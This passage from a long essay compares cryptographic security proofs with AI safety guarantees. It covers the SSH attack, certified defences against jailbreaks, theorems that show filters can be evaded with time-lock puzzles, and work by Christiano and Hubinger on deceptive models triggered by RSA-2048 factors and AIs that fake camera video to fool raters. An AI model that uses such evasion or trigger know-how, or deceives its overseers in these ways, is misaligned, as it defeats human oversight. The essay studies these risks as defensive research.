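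Anyone can guess 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴, but this attacker also learns whether the guess was right. Each failure ends the connection, so the attack is most useful against something that a client sends every time it reconnects, such as a password. Repeating the attack without regard to timing would take 2¹⁸ connections on average, but Albrecht and colleagues show that an attacker who times the attempts carefully needs at most 16,400. In their experiments, they reliably recovered 32 bits from a server they had altered to make success more likely. Against an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had.

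The low probabilities are mostly luck, because OpenSSH checked the length early to stop attackers from tying up the server with enormous packets. Without that check, the attack would always succeed, though it would need about two gigabytes of data on average.

The attack exploited behavior that the 2002 proof did not model, rather than a mistake in the proof. In the proof's model, decryption takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol, and there is no length field. A real server receives data in pieces and has to decrypt the length before it knows how many pieces to wait for, so an attacker can watch how much it accepts. OpenSSH also gave different errors for different failures. Making the errors identical would not have been enough because, as Albrecht and colleagues note, the checks run one after another and their timing could still reveal which one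 failed.

The version of SSH with random starting blocks is even more vulnerable than the original if a developer adds it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The attacker chooses two messages that differ only in their second block, which begins with 32 zeros in one message and with an acceptable packet length in the other. After receiving the encryption of one message, the attacker sends its first two blocks back as the start of a new packet. The server treats the first as the random starting block and the second as the beginning of the packet. It closes the connection if the length is zero and waits if the length is acceptable. The attacker therefore wins the guessing game every time, even though the scheme has a proof that nobody can win it. Computing the MAC over the ciphertext, which is secure against chosen ciphertexts in general, would not stop this attack on the length field.

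In their security advisory, OpenSSH's developers complained that the report they had received lacked technical detail and that they could not properly assess the impact. They first made the two length errors look the same, which stopped the recovery of 14 bits but not of 32. The next release used counter mode in preference to CBC. Counter mode resists the attack because the server decrypts a replayed block with a new counter value, so what the attacker learns about the result reveals nothing about the original plaintext.

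That was a good argument, but the 2002 proof for counter mode had the same omissions as the one for CBC. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) enlarged the game to cover them. Their adversary can deliver a ciphertext in fragments, which the receiver stores in a buffer and starts decrypting before the packet is complete. The model also includes the length field and the errors that the receiver sends. They proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in this game under reasonable assumptions about the block cipher and the MAC. Other cryptographers later found limitations in this model.

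Paterson and Watson write that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. The 2002 theorems still hold for the model they describe, but the claim that an SSH server behaves like that model failed, and no theorem could have supported that claim. In the terms used for AI guarantees, the 2002 guarantee ranged over every complete ciphertext but not every way to deliver one.

### How much the proofs are worth

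Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued more broadly, in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (circulated in 2004, published in 2007), that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. They also disliked calling a reduction a "proof", because the word suggests a certainty that an argument resting on an unproved assumption can't have.

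One of their examples was OAEP, the format that replaced the one Bleichenbacher attacked. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published it in 1994 with a proof that most people took to cover chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that it did not. Other researchers soon supplied a valid proof for OAEP combined with RSA, the version engineers were using. The standard survived, but it had relied on an incomplete argument for about three years.

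Koblitz and Menezes also warned about reductions that lose too much security. Suppose the best algorithm for the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction has to run the adversary 2³⁰ times to solve the problem. The proof then rules out only adversaries that take fewer than about 2⁵⁰ steps, and an ordinary computer can run that many within days or weeks. A paper that calls the scheme "provably secure" without stating this bound hides how weak the guarantee is.

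Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and he accused the article of philosophical flaws and misconceptions about what theoretical cryptography had been doing for 25 years. There is a good case for his side. Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof because there was a proof to check. Paterson and Watson could list what the SSH model left out, and then add it, because Bellare and colleagues had written the model down. Koblitz and Menezes are right, though, that a reader who sees only the word "proved" learns almost nothing about what the opponent was allowed to do.

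### Whether the record should worry alignment researchers

In the comments under *My research methodology*, Wei Dai (very probably the Dai who found the 2002 weakness in SSH) asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made him much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had Dai. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want something like security proofs for alignment before letting a system become potentially superintelligent, and what he would do if nobody could be confident that the definitions, assumptions and proofs were right.

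Christiano answered that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic after working through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that such cases are rare. He thought that theorists can usually describe a hypothetical attack on a practical system easily, and that systems fail because people don't care enough about security to act on such attacks. He expected that for almost any real system with a security proof, a layperson with a theoretical background could soon describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out.

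He then suggested, as a test, comparing the model in a paper about SSH with a modern implementation. He guessed that the model had a material weakness that somebody already knew about or that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort. He also asked whether serious observers had ever expected the proofs to cover every attack. If they hadn't, an attack from outside the model is not very surprising.

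The history of SSH gives each of them some support. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the 2002 proof acknowledged that decryption in SSH has several steps and can fail in several ways, but its model did not let the adversary tell these failures apart. The length field comes first in every packet, so anyone comparing the model with the specification could have noticed that the model left it out. This fits Christiano's view that the gaps are easy to see. Even so, about seven years passed before anyone published an attack that used this gap, and it affected some of the most widely used security software in the world. It is not much comfort that a gap is easy to see if people can neglect it for that long, and I expect AI developers under commercial pressure to neglect some too.

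Christiano also doubted the comparison itself. A cryptographer has to withstand an opponent who exists whatever the cryptographer does. In alignment, he wrote, the problem seems to be more about "avoiding the introduction of adversarial consequentialists", meaning systems that plan against their makers. It isn't clear that this contest would go the same way as the cryptographer's. His distinction seems right for choosing a training method, since SGD doesn't search for gaps in a safety argument, but it is much less reassuring once a misaligned model exists that could search for them.

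Christiano also doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments, experiments that test the main claims, and some years in which people try and fail to think of a plausible way for a method to go wrong. Cryptographers come to trust a block cipher in much the same way. They came to trust SSH differently, by repairing both the protocol and the security definition after an attack. Users could tolerate that because leaking 32 bits of plaintext does limited harm. If a system could do irreversible damage, people would have to find the gaps in the definition before anyone exploits them, which is a reason to look for failures on paper first.

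Specifying what the adversary chooses, sees and can compute applies to AI with little change, and so does the form of a reduction. If someone proves that a monitor for the server agent fails only when some well-studied problem is easy, the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as it does for counter mode.

Cryptographers' control over what they analyse does not carry over to a trained model. They choose their own algorithms, and choose simple ones. When CBC turned out to be hard to defend, OpenSSH's developers could switch to counter mode, which fits in a few lines and has a proof of about a page. The company has the same kind of control over the program that carries out its agent's commands, because its programmers write that program. But nobody can state the model's learned algorithm in a few lines, and if the algorithm is hard to prove anything about, the company can't replace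 one part of it with another that is easier to analyse. It can only train again and get a new algorithm that nobody has studied. Researchers have scrutinised the assumption that factoring is hard for decades, while they can only have studied an assumption about what a particular network has learned since that network was trained.

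## Guarantees over inputs

A guarantee over inputs assumes that a model's weights are fixed after training and that an adversary chooses its inputs. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, because "a small change to the input" has an obvious meaning for a photograph.

### Inputs near a known one

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Most papers cover a narrower kind, made by altering a correctly classified image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer.

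We can state a guarantee against this by treating an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the adversary's changes to those values as a list δ. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier is robust at an image x within radius R if it gives x + δ the same class as x for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

Adversarial training aims for this by putting the adversary into the training objective:

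min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct class of image x, E for the average over images, L for the loss, δ for the adversary's change to an image and ε for the largest change allowed. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of these losses as small as possible. In practice, training searches for a damaging δ by following the gradient of the loss uphill, then takes an ordinary SGD step on the altered images.

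The search may miss the true maximum, which is NP-hard to compute in general, so a network may still have bad inputs nearby even when the search finds none. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker under later attacks than their inventors had reported.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a real guarantee without analysing the network at all. They take any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify x, g adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image. Suppose f returns class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ below the certified radius

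R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two terms are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula works because shifting the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. A classifier that returns A almost everywhere in the old cloud can't return it rarely in the new one. The worst classifier consistent with p_A = 0.99 has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, 2.326 standard deviations from x. A shift of 1.0 is two standard deviations, which leaves the boundary 0.326 standard deviations away, so this classifier returns A for 63% of the copies. At a shift of 1.16 the share drops to one half, and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B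 alone, because f might be this worst classifier.

Verifying an arbitrary network is hard in the worst case, but smoothing avoids the problem by changing the system. The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size.

Estimating p_A is slow. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and used a statistical lower bound on p_A, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ at 0.5, the radius can't exceed about 1.9 even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class.

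The best classifier at radius 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of the test images. The best figures were 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A change of size 1 can turn one black pixel white, or alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so the radius 3 classifier got only 44% of unaltered images right, compared with 67% for the radius 0.5 classifier.

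The guarantee for each certified image covers every small change, but the 49% figure is an average over images. The specification also allows the smoothed classifier to abstain. An adversary who stays inside the radius can't make it give a wrong class, except with small probability, but may be able to make it decline to answer. Abstaining would be acceptable for an agent that must never destroy a backup, but much less acceptable for a self-driving car.

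Later methods improved these numbers considerably. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a method called DensePure reached 77.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 54.6% at radius 1.5. (The article prints both radii divided by 255, apparently by mistake.) The best ordinary classifier at the time got 91.0% of unaltered images right.

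### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small changes to inputs has little to do with security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to start from an image they didn't choose and make a change nobody could see, and found no compelling case. People who stream a boxing match illegally must keep the fight watchable, but their viewers will put up with cropping and thick borders. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

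The distance ‖δ‖ is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it makes ‖δ‖ large.

Small changes are still worth studying because the problem is precisely defined, researchers can measure progress on it, and a classifier that fails on small changes also fails on any larger range that includes them. But a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover a cropped image. Gilmer and colleagues mainly ask researchers who claim to improve security to start from a real system and write down what its attacker can do. For the server agent, the attacker might be a customer who writes a new support ticket, which can contain anything that fits in the form.

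### Certificates for prompts

Text has no natural measure of distance. Changing "keep" to "delete" reverses an instruction with a single word, and a paraphrase can preserve the instruction even if it changes every word. Certified defences for language models mostly measure an attack by the number of tokens or characters the attacker adds or changes, regardless of meaning.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Attackers had found that a filter or model which rejects a harmful request often accepts the same request with a string of odd-looking tokens attached. The procedure, erase-and-check, handles attached strings of up to d tokens as follows:

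1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the request on its own, erase-and-check also flags it with any ending of up to d tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ endings of 20 tokens, and erase-and-check needs only 21 runs of the filter to cover them all.

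The certificate also makes evaluation easy, because testers can run the filter on plain harmful requests, without attacks, and its accuracy there is a lower bound on the accuracy of erase-and-check under attack. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2, an open language model, to act as a filter, and it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. They also trained a small classifier for the purpose, which flagged all 120 of its test requests. Those 120 came from the same collection as its training examples, and even on similar requests, a classifier that misses one in fifty could still get a perfect score on 120.

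A filter that flags every prompt would also catch 100% of harmful ones, so the results on harmless prompts matter as much. Each additional shortened version the method tests is another chance for a false alarm. With d set to 20, erase-and-check accepted 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the small classifier.

The number of filter runs rises steeply if the attacker may put the extra tokens anywhere, because the procedure then has to try erasing every set of up to d tokens. A support ticket of 100 tokens with d = 6 would require more than a billion runs. In tests by Kumar and colleagues on much shorter prompts, the procedure took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six.

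The certificate covers only requests that the filter already flags in their plain form. If an attacker words a harmful request so that the filter classifies it as harmless, the certificate doesn't cover it. In the notation of the first section, the range is "for every ending of up to d tokens added to a request the filter flags", which is much smaller than "for every text the model might read".

SmoothLLM, another defence, is closer to randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If each copy fails to produce harmful output with probability α, the chance that at least half of them fail is

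Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

For ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. The formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) obtains α by assuming that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. The attacker doesn't have to use a string that satisfies this assumption.

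*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice, because an attack's success rate decays exponentially as more characters change rather than dropping to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and it takes its numbers from two known attacks. This weaker assumption makes the bound more believable for those two attacks, but it may still fail for an attack that nobody has measured.

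Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify against a limited number of changed tokens and need no assumption that attacks are fragile. They keep the fixed instructions in a prompt intact and randomly remove parts of the rest in each copy. The arithmetic behind such certificates is simple. Suppose each copy keeps 10 tokens out of 100, and the attacker has changed 3. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

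C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.73

so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the copies. If the model would have refused 80% of the copies of the unaltered request, it still refuses at least 53%, a majority. The difficulty is that a model that sees 10 tokens out of 100 may not recognise the request at all. Cheng and colleagues therefore train it to work with fragments.

In their tests on Llama 3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. These are measurements against particular attacks, not certified figures, so they can't be compared with the 92% and 100% for erase-and-check. The certificates also cover different sets of inputs, since Kumar and colleagues let the attacker add tokens and Cheng and colleagues let the attacker change them. Calling any one of them the strongest certified result would be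 misleading, and none comes close to covering free text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses attackers who spread a request over several messages.

### How long a prompt has to be

Two theorems limit what anyone can hope for here. In the first, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They assume that a model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

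P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Training may have made α tiny, but not zero. They make two further assumptions. The bad component has an average score of at most some negative number γ whatever the prompt, so nothing reforms it. And the two components stay distinguishable, which means that each new sentence of a text written by P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

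(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof is a version of Bayes' rule. A model continues a text in the way that fits it best, so each sentence typical of the bad component raises that component's weight by a factor of at least e^β on average. These increases soon make up for a small starting weight α. For example, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough if the bad component starts with a weight of one in a billion. If further training reduces the weight by another factor of a billion, the prompt needs about nine. If a company samples a thousand answers and keeps the best one, the prompt needs between one and two more sentences.

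Wolf and colleagues summarise this as a result about any behaviour with a non-zero probability, within the limits of their framework. Those limits are important because they exclude some models that can behave badly. For example, a model might behave perfectly except that, once in a billion words, it picks a word at random regardless of what came before. Every sentence has a non-zero probability under this model, yet no prompt makes a bad one likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it has no bad component that persists from sentence to sentence. Whether real language models contain such components is an empirical question, but how easily they take on characters suggests that many do.

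Wolf and colleagues mention that a limit on prompt length might serve as protection. This is right in principle, and is one reason to include a maximum length in the range of a guarantee. But the formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, not necessary. Under a shorter limit, the theorem no longer shows that an attack will succeed, but one could still work. A limit of five sentences would also leave the server agent unable to read its logs.

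### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues covers only the model itself, so one might put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can't work for some models. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve, even with many computers. In one standard design, the solver must square a number repeatedly modulo the product of two large primes, unless they know the primes, which give them a shortcut.

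The main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that can produce enough different prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a model and a second source, which generates prompts about as fast as the first, whose prompts make the model produce harmful outputs. Any filter that runs significantly faster than the model will fail to tell the two sources apart. In outline, the harmful instruction is locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. Since a useful filter has to let the innocent prompts through, it also lets the harmful ones through.

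This explains why you can't simply improve erase-and-check's filter until it flags everything harmful. It doesn't contradict the method's certificate, which covers only what the filter flags in the first place.

The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that can compute for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model, but a system may have enough computing power to judge requests without having the skills to carry them out. They also prove versions that cover every polynomial-time filter, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or a public key of its own.

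The theorem also shows only that at least one model exists that no fast filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct is contrived. They warn that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through Ethereum smart contracts, which used a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Their conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model is too strong for a company that trained its model and can examine it. It is more reasonable for a company that rents a model and can only send it queries, since that company cannot rule out that its model is one that no fast filter can protect.

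Ball and colleagues also consider filters on outputs. They prove that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that all of the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The proof uses a standard that nobody can evaluate directly. They point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is usually easy to recognise in a command to delete a backup, but not in a business plan that quietly harms some of a firm's customers.

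Filters also struggle with much less unusual prompts. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who tested classifiers meant to detect prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. The classifiers did about as well as chance on attacks that manipulate the context of a request.

### Acceptable behaviour on every input

A certificate for prompts starts from a list of harmful requests, but a misaligned model might act on something nobody would list, such as a date in a log file. In 2018 Christiano described what it would take to get a model that never fails catastrophically on any input. He called the difficulty of doing so one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

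The worst-case guarantee has to cover only what Christiano calls acceptable behaviour, so it is less demanding than it sounds. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* repeats Christiano's two conditions for the term: developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. It would be acceptable for the server agent to misdiagnose a crashed service, but not to wipe the backups. Usefulness therefore needs only an average-case guarantee, and the worst-case guarantee can be limited to acceptability, which is a much simpler property.

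Christiano also assumes an overseer who is considerably smarter than the model and can recognise a catastrophic output when shown it with its input. He hopes to build this overseer by amplification, in which many copies of a weaker system work together on each question. He then considers three techniques, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to each.

The first technique is adversarial training with a much freer adversary, which may present any input. Whenever an input makes the model do something catastrophic, the developers train the model on it. Christiano himself worries that the adversary will not have time to find every failure. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching would find 23 failures and a second year only one more. A model encounters far more situations in deployment than in training, so some of the remaining failures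 would presumably occur then. Developers can help the adversary by giving it more information about the model. Shah thought it plausible that the adversary would succeed with enough help, but very hard to know that it had.

Experience supports him so far. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won 97% of games and was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Another group found that a language model remained exploitable after extensive adversarial training. The article's main concern is helper systems such as the overseer. Training that rewards a model for outputs the overseer approves of also rewards outputs that fool the overseer, so the overseer needs its own worst-case guarantee.

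Verification, the second technique, would use a proof to cover every input at once. Christiano sees two obstacles, the size of the networks and the lack of a written specification. He thinks the size may be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and the property holds with some margin. For the missing specification, he suggests using a slow, careful model of the overseer as the specification, and proving that the fast model being verified never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic.

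Shah thought the specification alone came close to making verification unworkable. Most methods require a specification that can be consulted with little compute and as often as needed, and he expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the compute needed for verification. He also wasn't convinced that the number of consultations must be so large when the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. Neither offered figures. Christiano's answer seems right for "destroys no backup", which a random network would almost always satisfy, but much less convincing for "never misleads the administrator".

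Christiano also suggested avoiding a written specification by making the adversary stronger than any real one. Interval bound propagation, the method Agarwal tried, already does this. It in effect lets the adversary set each unit to any value in its range, even if no actual input produces that combination. If even this adversary can't cause a failure, no input can, and the proof is much shorter than a list of all inputs. Christiano wanted to extend a catastrophe detector to judge these impossible combinations too.

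The third technique is transparency, meaning tools that show what a network is computing. Christiano argues that it is easier than it seems to use these tools to catch malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm. SGD makes part of a network intelligent only by exercising it on training examples. A malign failure therefore has to use machinery that also runs during training, where people can observe it. He compares this to aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans always solve the problems they are given, but anyone who could read their thoughts would learn that they work only out of fear and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

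Shah at first took this to assume that models don't generalise beyond their training data, but withdrew the point when Christiano explained that it assumes only that intelligence comes from training. Shah's main objection was still that transparency tools add safety but can't guarantee it unless they are themselves guaranteed to reveal every way of failing in a form that people understand. Christiano also warns that if developers keep training away the failures that their tools reveal, they may end up with a model that has only the failures the tools can't reveal. He would treat the discovery of one potential catastrophe as a near miss and a reason to rework the whole project.

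### Inputs that nobody can construct

In adversarial training, the adversary may be unable to produce the dangerous input at all, which is a more basic problem than running out of time. Hubinger takes up Christiano's example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it reads the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody has published the factors. The model can recognise them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the failure in training. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and then the model will read them in deployment.

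The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The adversary can't fake the factors of RSA-2048, because the model checks them. But if the model's cue is a date after the end of its training, the adversary can write a false date into the input.

Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a class of inputs rather than produce a specific one. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which the adversary can write without knowing the factors. The overseer, who doesn't need the factors either, judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on such a text, and training penalises the model if it would.

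Christiano restricts which descriptions count. "Any input that makes the agent want to kill everyone" must be excluded, since a model can't behave well on inputs that are defined by its behaving badly. Hubinger prefers to allow every description α and to weight it by how likely it is to come up:

risk ≈ max over α of Pr[input fits α] × Pr[model acts unacceptably, given that the input fits α]

Both probabilities are about inputs in deployment. For a single description, their product is never larger than the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, and equals it if the description covers all the bad inputs. The troublesome description no longer needs a special rule, because if the model is good, the chance of meeting an input that fits it is close to zero.

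This convenience changes the guarantee from acceptable behaviour on every permitted description, in Christiano's version, to a low probability of failure on randomly drawn inputs, in Hubinger's. If the factors appear in one log file in a trillion, they add at most one in a trillion to the risk per file. That seems negligible unless someone who has learned about the trigger pastes the factors into a support ticket. To cover that case, the overseer has to include deliberate attacks when estimating what the agent will read.

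Relaxing the adversary's job also makes the overseer's harder, because the overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048 and has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. But a model can react only to conditions it can test, so a model that reacts to these factors must contain a computation that multiplies numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. By Christiano's argument about training, part of that computation should be active on ordinary inputs too, even if the numbers never match. The overseer therefore needs to consider only descriptions that correspond to a test the network contains.

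Hubinger requires that when the overseer concludes the risk is below some threshold, it actually is. When the risk is above the threshold, there must be a description that would convince the overseer, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Training must also be able to reach a model that the overseer is confident about, since an overseer who never approves a model is useless. These conditions must hold even if the model is trying to look harmless. They are hard to meet because the tools have to find one multiplication in a large network, and an attacker who plants a trigger can use cryptography to hide it.

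The overseer is also an amplified version of the model it oversees, so if the model is misaligned, the overseer may be too. Hubinger answers that the method only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every possible model. An earlier, trusted version could act as the overseer. If a model needs at least a certain number of training steps before it can deceive that version, the developers can inspect it at shorter intervals. When they find unacceptable behaviour, they search back for the step where it appeared and retrain from just before it. Shah's objection to transparency applies fully here, because an inspection that misses the test for the factors will pass the model, and the developers may then trust that model to inspect the next one.

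## Ranging over the algorithms a model might have learned

A guarantee over inputs concerns one set of weights. A developer who is still choosing a training method doesn't have those weights yet, and the training data won't determine which algorithm they carry out. Suppose every backup file in the server agent's training examples had a name ending in ".bak". One network might learn to spare any file that holds a copy of the database, and another might learn to spare any file whose name ends in ".bak". Both give the same output on every training example, so they have the same loss, and SGD could end up with either. They behave differently once the company buys a backup tool that gives its files a different ending.

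A guarantee over learned algorithms has to hold for both networks. If it ranges over every algorithm that fits the training data, the data alone can't support it, any more than a finite list of tests could in Yao's argument. A developer can therefore add something besides data, such as a monitor that reads the network's internals or a penalty that steers training towards some algorithms, or can leave out algorithms that training could not plausibly produce. Most of the disagreement is about which algorithms training could plausibly produce.

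### Proposing and breaking

In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method that prevents this no matter what neural networks turn out to learn. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the algorithm and looks again. He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning that it costs much more than ordinary training or produces a much weaker model. This rules out trivial solutions such as a switched-off agent.

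A commenter wrote the goal with two quantifiers: there is a training proposal such that, for every plausible world, the proposal is safe in that world. Researchers who study programming languages solve statements of this form with a loop:

1. Pick any proposal, and start with an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which the current proposal fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that world to the list, and find a proposal that works in every world on the list.
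4. Go back to step 2.

The loop is convenient because each search deals with only one quantifier. Step 2 keeps the proposal fixed, and step 3 only has to satisfy a short list of worlds.

When a computer runs this loop on a precisely defined problem, it can sometimes prove in step 2 that no failing case exists, whereas Christiano has to stop when nobody can think of one. Another commenter pointed out this difference, and Christiano answered that it hardly matters until he has an algorithm with no known failure story, which he thought was a long way off. Once he had one, he would try to explain why nobody can find a failure story, and that explanation might become a strong argument for safety.

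In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. This is a guess about whether people will stop being able to think of failure stories, so it isn't the probability that the strategy would be safe. If the search fails, he expects to have found simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, which would also be useful to know.

Christiano attributes his odds to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He thinks theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem of this kind or find out why they can't. He also compares an AI that plots against its makers to a computer that starts recording your keystrokes because you unzipped a malicious file, and thinks careful design should be able to rule out a failure so far from what anybody wanted. Commenters objected that this failure is the default result of optimising almost anything, and that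 nobody can yet sketch a design that avoids it. The objection is a good reason to distrust the odds, but the method doesn't depend on them.

### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano's first example is human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will record after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

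In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people can't see, and with enough influence the AI can tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look much better than any real future, so the search picks a plan that produces one. Christiano adds details to check that the story holds together. For example, the AI might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. He thinks something like this is fairly likely to happen eventually, but he would reject the algorithm even if it were unlikely, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

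Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which split the question of whether a plan is good into smaller questions and point out consequences that the raters missed. In the story of how this could fail, the AI got its knowledge through gradient descent, which searched through many possible models of the physical world and kept one that fit a great deal of video well. This model also predicts things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer.

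The assistants can't retrace how training arrived at this model, because the search took far more computation than an assistant has when it answers a question and produced too many intermediate results to store in an assistant's weights. If the developers refuse to use the model, they lose valuable predictions and fall behind. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of the cameras' view fake the videos, and the assistants can't tell.

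Imitative generalization instead searches only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and picks one that seems probable to them and lets them predict the videos. People who understand the model should then be able to work out whether anyone has hacked the cameras.

As a counterexample, Christiano imagines that the best model describes the world entirely in terms of atoms, and that the video data is easy to read off the simulated atoms. The model predicts every video without any reference to people or cameras. Adding the statement "these atoms are a camera" would make the model more complicated, and so less probable in advance, without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out. The resulting model predicts very well but can't answer questions about anything people care about.

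This story is inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by supposing that the AI uses shortcuts as unfamiliar to people as a description in atoms would be. He concluded that the repaired story could probably happen.

A commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they can't predict the things they care about, and have the AI look for another model. They could, but a model restricted to familiar concepts might predict less well, which would make the algorithm uncompetitive.

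### Two reporters that fit the same data

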